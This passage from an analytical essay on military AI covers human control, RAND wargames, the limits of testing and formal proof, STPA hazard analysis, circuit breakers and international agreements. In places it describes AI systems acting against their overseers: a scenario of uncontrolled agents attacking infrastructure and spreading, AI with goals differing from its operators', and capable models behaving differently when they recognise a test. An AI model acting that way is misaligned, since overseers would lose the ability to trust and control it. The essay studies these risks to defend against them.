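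The Iran campaign meets their definition because only one side was a great power. Two cases from it, the wartime prototypes at US Transportation Command and the bypassed data warnings before the Minab strike, offer some evidence for the claim about haste but little about misaligned AI, because neither involved an AI with aims of its own. War can also make commanders more cautious, as when they ordered the Patriot batteries to standby in 2003.

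In the second pathway, a fragile state in a long war may lose officials and officers and use AI to replace them in intelligence, coordination and decision-making. A misaligned system would then have more information and more power. The risk could shrink, or even reverse, if the AI supported the remaining staff instead of replacing them. AI can also gain wide access without a staff shortage, as at the Pentagon, where a large workforce has built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil.

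In the third pathway, many different AI systems and people act on one another in the middle of a war, which makes it hard to notice that something is going wrong, identify the cause and step in. This pathway is the closest to interaction effects, and Kempkey and colleagues regard it as the most speculative. They add that AI monitoring and public data such as satellite images could make failures easier to see.

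They write that all three pathways depend on smaller powers and armed groups getting hold of highly capable AI. That condition seems too strict for their definition, because a great power at war with a weaker state already has the best models available. The haste pathway is plausible enough to justify planning now, while the other two mainly justify more research.

### The hearing of 16 September 2026

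In September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on some of these concerns. The commission is not one of the committees that oversee the armed forces. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed decision-support systems, accountability and the erosion of meaningful human control among the subjects.

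According to Oliverio, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. In June, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) had gone further by calling for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions.

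The notice listed no serving officer, Pentagon official or software company, so the hearing is better evidence of what informed outsiders fear than of how targeting cells work. Members of the committees with more access may not know much more. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* quotes Representative Rob Wittman, a member of the House Armed Services Committee, as confident that a human is in the loop during strikes. Wittman and the witnesses could both be right, because the invented headquarters also had a person in the loop.

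A House bill from July would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The officer would have caught the grain trucks by following that rule, if given the time. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), an essay on the same bill, argues that the question of human authority cannot be reduced to "who clicks last".

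### Meaningful human control or meaningful human command

The grain-truck approval lacked what has usually been called, for more than a decade, meaningful human control, though the term has no agreed definition. An influential 2015 proposal by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre has three parts. First, people make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether an attack is lawful. Third, the weapon has been designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that they can control it effectively.

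*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that the concept no longer fits because it assumes machines with little autonomy and a person who micromanages them, which becomes impossible when one soldier has many robots and a weak radio link. The paper notes that the UN expert group on autonomous weapons has moved to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

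Their proposed replacement, meaningful human command, borrows from mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army that NATO has adopted. A commander states the purpose of an operation, assigns roles, sets rules and limits, and monitors progress. Subordinates choose how to achieve the purpose. Meaningful human command would treat capable machines somewhat like subordinates, so the person would be responsible for the intent and the limits but would not approve each act.

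Setting limits in advance could give people more control in some situations. A ship's captain who has an hour to set limits on a missile-defence system, such as which area it covers, what speeds count as a threat and how many interceptors it may use, has more time to think than an officer who has 20 seconds to approve each launch. However, the captain has to set those limits without knowing the details of each case.

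The weakness of this argument is that it compares machines with subordinates. Mission command depends on mutual trust and shared understanding, and Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No" when they ask whether machines can meet several of its principles. A good lieutenant can tell when an order no longer serves its purpose, but most of the trading agents with the collapsing share could not. A clearer statement of intent would not have saved the plane at the air base either. A human-level AI might have noticed the missing flight plans, so the case for command gets stronger as machines improve. Command also makes testing more important, because a commander who does not review each act has to know beforehand how the system behaves near its limits.

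### The argument that slower forces will lose

Lacey goes much further, arguing that after about 2030 AI will entirely control at least the early, decisive battles of a war, and that any country that keeps people in the loop or even on the loop will lose. His claim assumes artificial general intelligence, which he describes as AI that does every cognitive task at least as well as people. He expects it by 2035 at the latest, though he notes that many analysts think such forecasts underestimate friction and bottlenecks. He also thinks officers will need to understand war more deeply than ever.

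The argument for delegating decisions is serious. In missile defence and network defence, the ship or network can already be lost while waiting for approval, so refusing to delegate there does not keep a person in control of the outcome. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants tighter rules, also accepts that the case for military autonomy is serious. Its main concern is that modern AI is spreading beyond the bounded systems of the past into many more kinds of operation.

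The argument is weaker for operations that do not need such speed. The building in Minab had stood in the same place for years, so the attackers could have spent another hour checking it with very little disadvantage. A force that wins an exchange in seconds may also have started a war that its government did not want.

His point about education raises a difficulty, because officers learn to judge intent and risk partly by making the many smaller decisions that machines would take over. Exercises with the software switched off could replace some of that experience.

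It is reasonable to delegate by task. Machines should act first where the action is defensive, brief and tightly limited, and people should keep the decision where a delay would do little harm or a mistake could widen a war. Armed forces already do some of this with missile defence. This division is hard to maintain under fire, when almost every delay seems harmful.

### RAND's exercises on regaining control

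The approving officer has authority but too little knowledge. RAND found the same gap at the top of government in exercises that began in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In each, about a dozen people played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security.

In the game, the players first learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. A game week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through networks worldwide and were taking over factories, for no known reason.

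In every run the players argued about who was behind the attack, because the best responses to each possible attacker were incompatible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to mobilise before China could move on Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. Wrongly blaming China could therefore have set the United States against the country whose cooperation it needed most.

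They also doubted that they could switch off the affected systems. They did not know which machines were most at risk, whether a coordinated shutdown was feasible or what it would do to the economy. Much of the equipment and most of the AI expertise belonged to private companies. For lack of anything better, they used the government's standard list of critical infrastructure sectors.

Smith and colleagues cannot say how likely such a crisis is, because they wrote the runaway agents into the scenario. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, 11 of them in the last session, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest. The researchers also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. Still, all four groups got stuck on identifying the cause and stopping the machines, and the group made up entirely of officials did no better.

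The players found measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They would harden the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Their questions about shutdown also implied that the machines themselves need off switches and manual backups. Engineers have to install those before a crisis, and somebody has to know which machines have them.

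## Why testing and proof miss some interactions

An off switch or manual backup is useful in a crisis only if it works while everything around it is running, and the obvious way to find out is to test it. Engineers divide this work into verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification is right for the job.

A system can pass verification and fail validation. The Mars Polar Lander's software met its specification, but the specification was wrong about what a signal from the legs meant. The Aegis system on the USS Vincennes had no indicator to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and no test against the requirements could have revealed this, because the requirements didn't call for one. In the invented air base example, both programs would have passed verification on the morning of the accident.

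Validation is harder because testers have to compare the specification with the world rather than with a finished document. For a military system, that world includes the enemy and a great deal of other software. Most interaction effects go undetected at this stage. The people who wrote the specification for the air base's battery thought about aircraft and flight plans, and had no particular reason to think about a program that guarded the network.

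### How many combinations there are

Testing the parts together would help, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. In a system of *N* components, the number of different groups of *k* components is

$$\binom{N}{k} = \frac{N!}{k!\,(N-k)!}$$

For a system of 200 components, a single test bench that ran day and night and spent one hour on each group would need this long:

| Components per group | Number of groups | Time needed |
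|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19,900 | 2.3 years |
| 3 | 1,313,400 | 150 years |
| 4 | 64,684,950 | 7,400 years |

The air base accident required three components: the network guard, the flight-plan server and the battery. Testing them in pairs would have found nothing wrong. The guard correctly isolates a server that sends odd traffic, and the server correctly sends plans to the battery. The guard and the battery have no direct link, so testing those two alone would also show no fault. Adding a 201st component would create 200 new pairs and 19,900 new triples, and testing those triples would take more than two years.

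These figures overstate the problem for ordinary software. Many components never affect each other. A full rehearsal also runs all 200 at once, so it includes every triple, though each in only one of its possible states. If each component has just two settings, about 100 well-chosen tests of the whole system can cover every combination of settings for every triple.

That shortcut works only if somebody has listed the settings in advance. At the air base, the list would have had to include "flight-plan server cut off", and an engineer who had thought of that would already have found most of the problem. No short list can cover an AI component that reads text, because each new message is a new condition.

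### What a run of clean tests can show

Testers who cannot try every combination can still estimate how often a system fails. Suppose it fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. If that chance is below 5%, a clean run would be surprising, so a clean run is good evidence that the true rate is lower. The borderline rate follows from

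$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system has no failures in *n* trials, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses therefore takes about 3 million trials without a failure, and a single failure raises the number to about 4.7 million. At an hour each, 3 million trials would take 342 years on one test bench, or about four months on a thousand simulators.

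Ordinary test programmes are too small to rule out rare errors. A thousand trials of a Patriot battery without an error would show only that it wrongly engages a friendly aircraft in fewer than 3 of every 1,000 encounters. There were millions of possible encounters in Iraq, so an error rate below that limit could still produce thousands of mistakes.

Even 3 million trials without a failure would be weaker evidence of safety than they seem. The rule assumes that the system stays the same and that the trials resemble its real use, and neither assumption is safe in war.

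An enemy deliberately looks for the rare inputs that make software fail. If one message in a million does so, random trials will seldom include it. But an enemy who discovers that message can send it repeatedly, and the software will fail every time until somebody fixes the flaw.

A software update changes the system, so strictly speaking the count of trials goes back to zero. A force that updated its software every two weeks would have to run about 2.5 trials per second to complete 3 million before the next version. In practice, testers rerun a selection of old tests (regression testing) and assume that the other results still hold. The air base accident started with a routine update to a server that neither program's testers were responsible for. AI will probably make updates more frequent by making them easier to write. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper,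 2026) reports that the Pentagon already has guidance for such development, in force since 8 September.

Testing can miss failures that happen only in a crisis, because crises are rare. Suppose crisis conditions occur in one trial in 100,000, and the system fails in 1% of those trials and never in any other. Three million trials would include about 30 under crisis conditions, and there is a 74% chance that none of the 30 would fail. The testers would then report a failure rate below one in a million. This would be correct, since the overall rate is one in 10 million, but the system would still fail in 1% of its uses in a crisis.

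Testers can get around this by simulating only crises. But if the simulator's designers left something out, it is missing from all 3 million trials, and the trials are then not independent evidence about the real world, however many there are.

### What formal proof can guarantee

A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a program, or a model of one, always has a certain property. A separate program can check every step. The great advantage of a proof over testing is that it can cover every possible state of a system at once, by reasoning from the system's structure. If each of the 200 components can be in two states, the whole system has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ possible states, far too many to test.

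A related method, model checking, searches every sequence of events that a simplified model of the system allows, usually up to a maximum length. If engineers had modelled the guard, the server, the battery and the friendly aircraft together, the search would have found the accident within a few steps.

Proofs about real software used to take a huge amount of work. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Researchers finished its proof in 2009, after around 11 person-years, not counting work on the tools. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code, whereas a modern weapon can have millions.

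AI changed this in 2026. AI agents can now write machine-checked proofs of famous theorems in days or weeks instead of the years specialists would have needed, and proofs about software use the same kind of checker. The checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the last, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote it. Armed forces could soon have proofs for a lot of code that was previously too expensive to prove. That would remove many ordinary bugs, including some that now contribute to interaction effects.

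Even when a proof takes less work to produce, it only shows that a system meets its specification. For the battery at the air base, a useful theorem might be that if the list contains the flight plan of every friendly aircraft that is due, the battery never recommends firing at one of them. That theorem could have been proved, and it would have been true on the night of the accident. The plane was shot down because the list was empty, so the theorem's condition was not met.

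The Patriot failure at Dhahran in 1991 is a real example of the same problem. The battery's clock error grew by about 0.0034 seconds per hour. After eight hours it was under three hundredths of a second, which did little harm. A proof that the battery could track a Scud could have been valid if it assumed that crews restarted the computer every eight hours. But the battery had been running for about 100 hours, and the error had reached a third of a second, long enough for a Scud to travel more than half a kilometre.

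A prover cannot verify an assumption of this kind, because whether crews restart their computers depends on what the crews do. Proof does at least force engineers to write their assumptions down, where someone can question them. A human-level AI could help find and check these assumptions. If asked what would have to be true for the battery's theorem to matter, it might well list a working connection to the flight-plan server, and it could search the logs for nights when the connection was down. This is ordinary investigation rather than proof, so the checker cannot certify that the list of assumptions is complete.

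Proof is even more limited when the component is an AI model that judges whether an attack is real, because nobody can write a complete specification to prove it against. Engineers can prove narrower properties, such as that slight changes to a particular image never change the label that a small model gives it. They can also prove that the code around a model never passes on a command to fire without an officer's key. That guarantee holds however the model behaves, but the model could still mislead the officer into using the key.

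### Searching for unsafe commands

Tests cannot reach every combination and proofs depend on their assumptions, so engineers need a way to decide which combinations and assumptions to worry about. Hazard analysis is the search for ways a system could cause harm, ideally before the system is built. Older methods mostly start from a broken part and follow its effects, or start from an accident and work back to the parts that would have to break, so they are much less likely to find an accident in which nothing breaks.

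Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from control instead. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) presents it as the practical companion to her account of accidents. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent, such as shooting down a friendly aircraft. They then diagram who or what controls what, including every command and all the feedback. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous and how the controller could come to give it then.

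A command can be dangerous in four ways, and the analysts check all of them. At the air base, the results for one command from each program might look like this:

| How the command can be unsafe | Battery recommends firing | Guard disconnects a machine |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | A hostile aircraft reaches the base | Malicious code spreads |
| It does harm when given | The aircraft is friendly but its plan is missing | The machine supplies the battery's flight plans |
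| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software recommends firing before a new plan has loaded | The guard acts while a friendly aircraft is on its way |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The advice stays on screen after the crew has identified the aircraft | The server stays cut off after its traffic returns to normal |

The second row describes the accident. An analyst who asked how the battery could recommend firing at a friendly aircraft would find that the software does not distinguish an empty list from a missing one. The remedy is a new requirement that the battery show the officer when the list is unavailable. This analysis does not depend on a broken part or an estimate of probability.

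The analysis can miss interactions if the diagram is incomplete. If the analysts drew the battery and left out the network guard, they would still find that the battery depends on the list, but they might never learn how easily the list can disappear. An AI agent that creates its own links makes a complete diagram even harder to draw.

### The missile defence analysis

The Missile Defense Agency, which develops American defences against ballistic missiles, used the method in the mid-2000s for a "non-advocate" safety assessment, meaning one done by people who were not responsible for promoting the system. The agency was joining independently developed elements into one layered defence, which was meant to attack a missile as it climbed, in mid-flight and as it came down (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006, *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*).

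The main hazard was an interceptor launched by mistake. Analysing each element alone could not show how likely that was, because a launch order passes through several of them. Leveson illustrates the problem with a fictional interceptor system in which a mistaken "fire enable" command lets the launch station accept launch orders. The command launches nothing by itself, but a second mistake that would otherwise have been harmless can now fire an interceptor.

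Leveson has reported that the assessment of the real system found so many ways an accidental launch could happen that the agency delayed deployment and testing for six months to fix them. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as its designers intended. The details are not public, so outsiders cannot judge how likely any of the scenarios was. The delay is still fairly strong evidence that the findings were serious, because an agency under pressure to deploy would not have accepted it for trivial ones.

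The broader case for STPA comes largely from its supporters. The *STPA Handbook*, which Leveson wrote with John Thomas, cites many comparisons with older techniques. In all of them, STPA found every scenario the older techniques found and many more, often ones that involved software and in which no part had failed. But Leveson's 2026 article says that scientific comparisons are only beginning, which suggests that the earlier ones were mostly case studies rather than controlled trials. A method that produces more scenarios will also tend to produce more that could never happen, and somebody has to sort through them. A long list of scenarios also doesn't show how many the analysts missed.

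Hazard analysis and testing work better together than either does alone. In the MIT doctoral thesis *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, Montes (2015) argues that testers evaluate safety as they evaluate performance, by isolating components and measuring their reliability. Many modern systems cannot be taken apart this way without losing the behaviour that matters. Montes proposes using STPA to guide the tests. For the system of 200 components, this might mean testing only a few hundred of the 1,313,400 triples, chosen because one part can remove information that another part needs. The test bench could finish 300 of them in under two weeks.

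### An imagined combat drone run by human-level AI

Hazard analysis can also deal with systems that do not exist yet. In *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024) applied two methods to an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft system run by artificial general intelligence.

The first method, Work Domain Analysis Broken Nodes, begins with a map of what a system is for. The map has the overall purpose at the top and priorities, functions and physical equipment below it, with links showing which support which. Analysts then "break" each node by supposing that the system no longer achieves it, and trace the effects. The second method, Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork Broken Links, maps tasks, people, machines and the information that passes between them, and analysts break the links instead of the nodes. At the air base, they would break the link that carries flight plans to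 the battery, the failure that led to the loss of the plane. They may find it harder to catch a link that keeps working but carries a distorted message, like the brigade's report of six trucks.

Salmon and colleagues sorted the risks they found into five classes:

- Sub-optimal performance risks, in which the AI does its job badly.
- Goal alignment risks, in which its goals differ from those of the people it works for.
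- Super-intelligence risks, which come from abilities beyond those of people.
- Over-control risks, in which one part of the system has too much control over others.
- Enfeeblement risks, in which people lose skills or influence because the AI does the work.

Salmon and colleagues concluded that existing defence design processes can manage most of the sub-optimal performance risks. Conventional safety management had never encountered two of the classes, goal alignment and super-intelligence. Safety managers have plenty of experience with equipment that fails, but none with equipment that pursues its own goals. For all risks other than sub-optimal performance, Salmon and colleagues want new controls on the AI's developers, inside the AI itself and in the organisations around it.

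The findings are expert judgements about an invented aircraft, and no accident or trial exists to check them against. They are mostly useful for showing where familiar methods are no longer enough. Even the reassuring findings deserve some doubt, because the Minab strike and the Patriot shootdowns both happened under existing defence processes, and neither involved an AI with goals of its own.

### Testing whole groups of agents

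GPT-4o behaved differently alone than it did in the booking chain, which suggests that component tests are less informative for teams of AI agents. A force therefore has to test the whole team to learn how it will behave.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), treats this as a question of who controls the agents. One organisation may govern every agent in a system, several organisations may put their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, or agents may meet in an open environment with no common authority. In each successive case, failures arise that a single organisation has less power to prevent. The report also lists the evaluation of groups of agents among the areas that still lack methods and standards.

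Their examples come from business, but the three stages fit armed forces well. A brigade can test all its own agents together. Allies could do the same if each let the others see its software, but they may be reluctant to. Opposing forces are at the third stage, and no enemy will share its system for testing. Testers can build a stand-in from intelligence reports, but these may be out of date, and inspections between states could at best supply some of the missing information.

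A good group test would interfere with the team while it worked. Testers could cut a link, delay a message, withdraw the reason for an order without withdrawing the order, or have one agent report false values. They should read the messages between agents as well as the final score. They could do this cheaply in a digital twin, a simulation kept up to date with the real system. In a review of weapons testing, GAO recommended that the Pentagon's policies require digital twins, repeated testing during development, and involvement of testers from the start. The department agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly with five and not at all with one. A twin can reveal interactions that nobody expected only if it runs the real software, because simplified copies contain only the interactions their builders knew about.

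The problem of too many combinations, described earlier, is worse when testing groups of agents. A team of ten agents, each of which could run on any of three models, has 59,049 possible versions even if the instructions stay the same. Staff have built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil, which makes about 5 billion possible pairs. The great majority of these pairs will never exchange a message, but the department would need to know which ones do. A capable model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, so a clean result is weaker evidence about such a model than about a simpler program.

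Even so, group tests are probably the best available evidence about groups. Although they cannot establish a failure rate as low as one in a million, they can find failures that occur one time in ten, and several failures in the simulated offices were more common than that.

### What American rules require

The main American rules for testing autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It is meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. Developers must verify, validate and test these weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. After the software changes, testers must check that its safety features still work. Senior officials must also approve autonomous weapons before development begins and again before they enter service, though some systems, including certain defensive ones, are exempt.

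These standards are demanding on paper, and they cover updates and enemies, two things that undermine a clean test record. They are weak on interaction effects because they apply only to weapons. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, so at the air base it would cover the battery but not the network guard. Because an officer approves each shot, the battery would count as semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review. A platform like Maven, which suggests targets but fires nothing, may not count as a weapon.

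Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* suggests that autonomy may come to lie more in a network of connected platforms than in any one weapon, which would make rules written for single weapons harder to apply. It also describes a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not make clear whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one. Until that is clear, testers cannot verify that the swarm's software complies with the directive in such a case.

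CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring the flight-plan server and the battery into one test. But the weapon system would then have hundreds of components, and a change to any database might require new tests. The Pentagon would need a rule for deciding which changes mattered, and STPA or a similar method would be a sensible basis for it.

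President Trump ordered an update of the directive on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The update was due by 3 September, with a review every year after that. By early December there was no public sign of a new version, though the Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it. Senator Ruben Gallego had warned Hegseth in a letter that an update that weakened safeguards or reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

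The memorandum contains useful measures for testing. It calls for standard methods of testing, verifying and validating AI across the national security agencies within 120 days, and for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. It also says no company may materially change an AI system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help with updates, because testers cannot retest a system after a change they don't know about.

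Other requirements in the same document make testing harder. Agencies must adopt the most advanced models quickly, to close the gap with what the public can use, and each new model makes the test results for the old one less relevant. Agencies must also set up exchanges to share data and models. Shared models take fewer resources to test well, but they can introduce common-cause failures across agencies that used to make separate mistakes.

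Congress may add its own rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would require fail-safe mechanisms, ways for people to intervene, and records of how a system selects targets. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could do more to reveal interaction effects than the rest of the bill, because two harmless incidents in different programmes may only look related to someone who can see both. But people might not report honestly, given what Sagan found about learning from close calls in the nuclear forces. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon, and in the summer the Arms Control Association considered it uncertain whether the Senate language would reach final passage.

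### The people who check the tests

The Senate draft would give much of the work to the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent testing office. The services run most weapons tests, and DOT&E checks that the tests are adequate and reports on the results.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support, according to the Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet*. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* reports that the office lost more than half its staff, while Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the loss at nearly 100 civilian posts. The higher figure may include contractors, since news reports in 2025 put the entire staff at 94.

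The Pentagon justified the cuts as a way to save money and remove duplicated work, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes did streamline some processes. It also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. These problems make interaction effects especially hard to find. An officer new to air defence can still confirm that a battery passed its tests, but is less likely to ask what happens to it when the network goes down.

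The office also oversees fewer weapons. According to POGO, 99 programmes came off its oversight list. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the list included just 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track route, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of such programmes. A service may still thoroughly test its own weapons that are not on the list. But nobody is specifically responsible for finding interactions between weapons from different services, and an independent office that oversees both weapons is one of the few places where someone might look for them.

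The Senate's draft bill would have the office check autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Outsiders will also find it harder to tell how the office copes. It published its last annual report in March, and in August *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was ending the public versions.

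## Design limits and agreements between states

No matter how many people test a system, they will miss some interactions, so engineers also need ways to limit the damage from unforeseen failures. A household fuse, for example, melts when the current gets too high, whatever the cause, and the electrician can look for the fault afterwards. The military equivalents require giving up speed, money or information, and an enemy can exploit most of them.

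### Separate networks

Keeping two systems on separate networks blocks every interaction that would travel over a link between them, including those nobody has thought of. If the battery at the invented air base had received its flight plans over its own network, the network guard could not have cut them off. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which followed a meeting of more than 60 specialists, lists among its policy options a special testing regime for AI in nuclear-related systems, with attention to "air-gapped" versions, which run on computers with no outside connection.

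The main drawback of separate networks is that information may not reach the people who need it, as when the analyst's note about the Minab school never reached the people who chose targets. They also get software updates late, and busy staff may carry files across on USB sticks. The Stuxnet malware probably reached the controllers of Iran's uranium centrifuges that way.

A one-way link, which physically allows data to flow in only one direction, is a useful compromise. Nuclear warning staff could use one to send data to conventional commanders, and no false track could come back through it. But separating networks does not prevent interactions outside them, such as the jamming in the imagined strait.

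### Different suppliers and models

Using several different models to check one another is a defence against common-cause failure. Suppose three models from three suppliers examine each radar track. Each misses 5% of hostile missiles and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless tracks, and their errors are unrelated. The results depend on how many must agree before the battery treats a track as hostile:

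| Models that must agree | Hostile missiles missed | False alarms on harmless tracks |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.01% | 3% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| All three | 14% | 0.0001% |

The two-of-three rule misses fewer missiles and gives fewer false alarms than a single model. But if a fifth of each model's errors came from a cause that affected all three, the rule would miss 1.5% of missiles and give false alarms on 0.2% of harmless tracks.

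Errors often have shared causes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately to one specification, for a simple missile interceptor. Across a million test cases, the programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated. The fact that models come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that their errors are independent. A better check is to give all the models the same difficult cases and count how often they make the same mistake.

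An armed force that wants this protection has to pay for several systems and decide in advance what crews should do when the systems give different answers. With Maven, the Pentagon has been moving toward a single system instead.

### Limits on rate and area

A cap on how much a system can do per minute slows feedback loops and spreading faults. If the system can take at most *r* actions per minute, and staff need *T* minutes to notice a problem and stop it, the number of unwanted actions is at most

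$$D = rT$$

A network guard capped at disconnecting five machines a minute would cut off at most 60 if its staff took 12 minutes to step in. Without a cap, it could disconnect a whole base in that time. In the strait, a cap at twice the strength of the original noise would have stopped the growth in jamming at the fourth response.

The cap also applies during a real attack, so malicious code that infects 20 machines a minute will spread faster than a defensive system that can isolate only five a minute. A limit on area has a similar drawback. An air-defence battery that cannot fire outside a fixed zone leaves everyone beyond it undefended, and an enemy who learns the boundary can fly around it.

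### Circuit breakers and fallback states

A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when a measurement passes a threshold, as the exchange's five-second pause did in the 2010 crash. It suits feedback loops that move too fast for anyone to diagnose. The delay itself may be valuable. One speaker at the Federation of American Scientists meeting said slow responses can calm a nuclear crisis, because diplomacy between people takes time.

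A breaker reacts only to what it measures. At the air base, a breaker that counted recommendations to fire would have counted only one that night and not tripped, whereas one that monitored the number of flight plans would have tripped as soon as the list dropped to zero. A breaker should also run on separate equipment from the system it monitors, or one fault could disable both.

Designers then have to choose a fallback state, which is what the system does after the breaker trips or its data disappear. They must choose it in advance because nobody will have time in the moment. The air base battery could have stopped recommending fire and displayed "flight plans unavailable" with an instruction to call the control tower.

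Fallback states need regular practice, which takes time away from other training. A fallback that people don't understand can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. On the USS John S. McCain, the backup steering mode contributed to the ship's 2017 collision.

### Missile defence, where stopping can kill

An air-defence battery has no default action that is nearly always safe, because holding fire can lead to as many deaths as firing. A lift, by comparison, can stop at the nearest floor.

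Suppose a battery protects a port in wartime and fires automatically at missiles and drones. Its designers worry about false tracks, so they add a breaker that halts automatic fire for one minute if the battery launches more than six interceptors within a minute. If random faults trip the breaker once a month, the chance that the battery is paused when a particular missile arrives is about 1 in 43,000. But an enemy who learns the rule can raise that chance to close to 100% by sending seven cheap drones and timing a ballistic missile to arrive during the pause.

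A better breaker would narrow what the battery does instead of stopping it. During the pause, the battery could still fire automatically at tracks that no aircraft could produce and leave the rest to an officer. A ballistic missile travelling at 2 kilometres a second and tracked from 60 kilometres away leaves 30 seconds to respond, but no military aircraft in service flies at even half that speed. A cruise missile can look much more like an aircraft, but at 250 metres a second from 20 kilometres away, it leaves 80 seconds. So the threats that are easiest to confuse with friendly aircraft often leave more time for a person to check.

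There are exceptions. A supersonic sea-skimming missile may appear over the horizon only half a minute before it reaches a ship, and an attack by 40 cruise missiles at once would leave the officer two seconds for each.

This fallback would probably have saved the British Tornado that a Patriot battery mistakenly shot down in 2003, because the aircraft was flying far too slowly to qualify for automatic fire. It would not have prevented the Patriot launch that killed an American F/A-18 pilot the same year, because the computers had falsely reported a ballistic missile. Preventing that launch would have required confirmation from a radar that did not share the error. Waiting for confirmation takes seconds, and the enemy can jam the link between the radars.

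Designers can also make it harder for an enemy to trigger a breaker deliberately. An enemy can easily supply extra tracks but will find it harder to make two programs inside the battery disagree. Neighbouring batteries could have different, secret thresholds, and their software could prevent them from all pausing at once. A full stop makes sense mainly when another battery covers the same area, or in peacetime, when an unknown track is much more likely to be an airliner than a missile.

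### What states have promised

A state can adopt all these measures alone, but it cannot install them in its opponent's forces. States' promises so far mostly concern human control, and few deal with interactions between systems.

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty, and it does not define human control or provide a way to verify it. Biden left office two months later. The statement also does not cover the warnings and forecasts on which a president would base the decision.

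Governments can understand even basic terms differently. In the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found broad agreement that people should stay in control of nuclear decisions, but states have not said which actions this covers. One government might mean a human in the loop and another a human on the loop. In China, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) refers mainly to software for command systems, while the American definition also covers the infrastructure for warning, planning and directing forces. The same promise about NC3 could therefore cover different equipment in each country.

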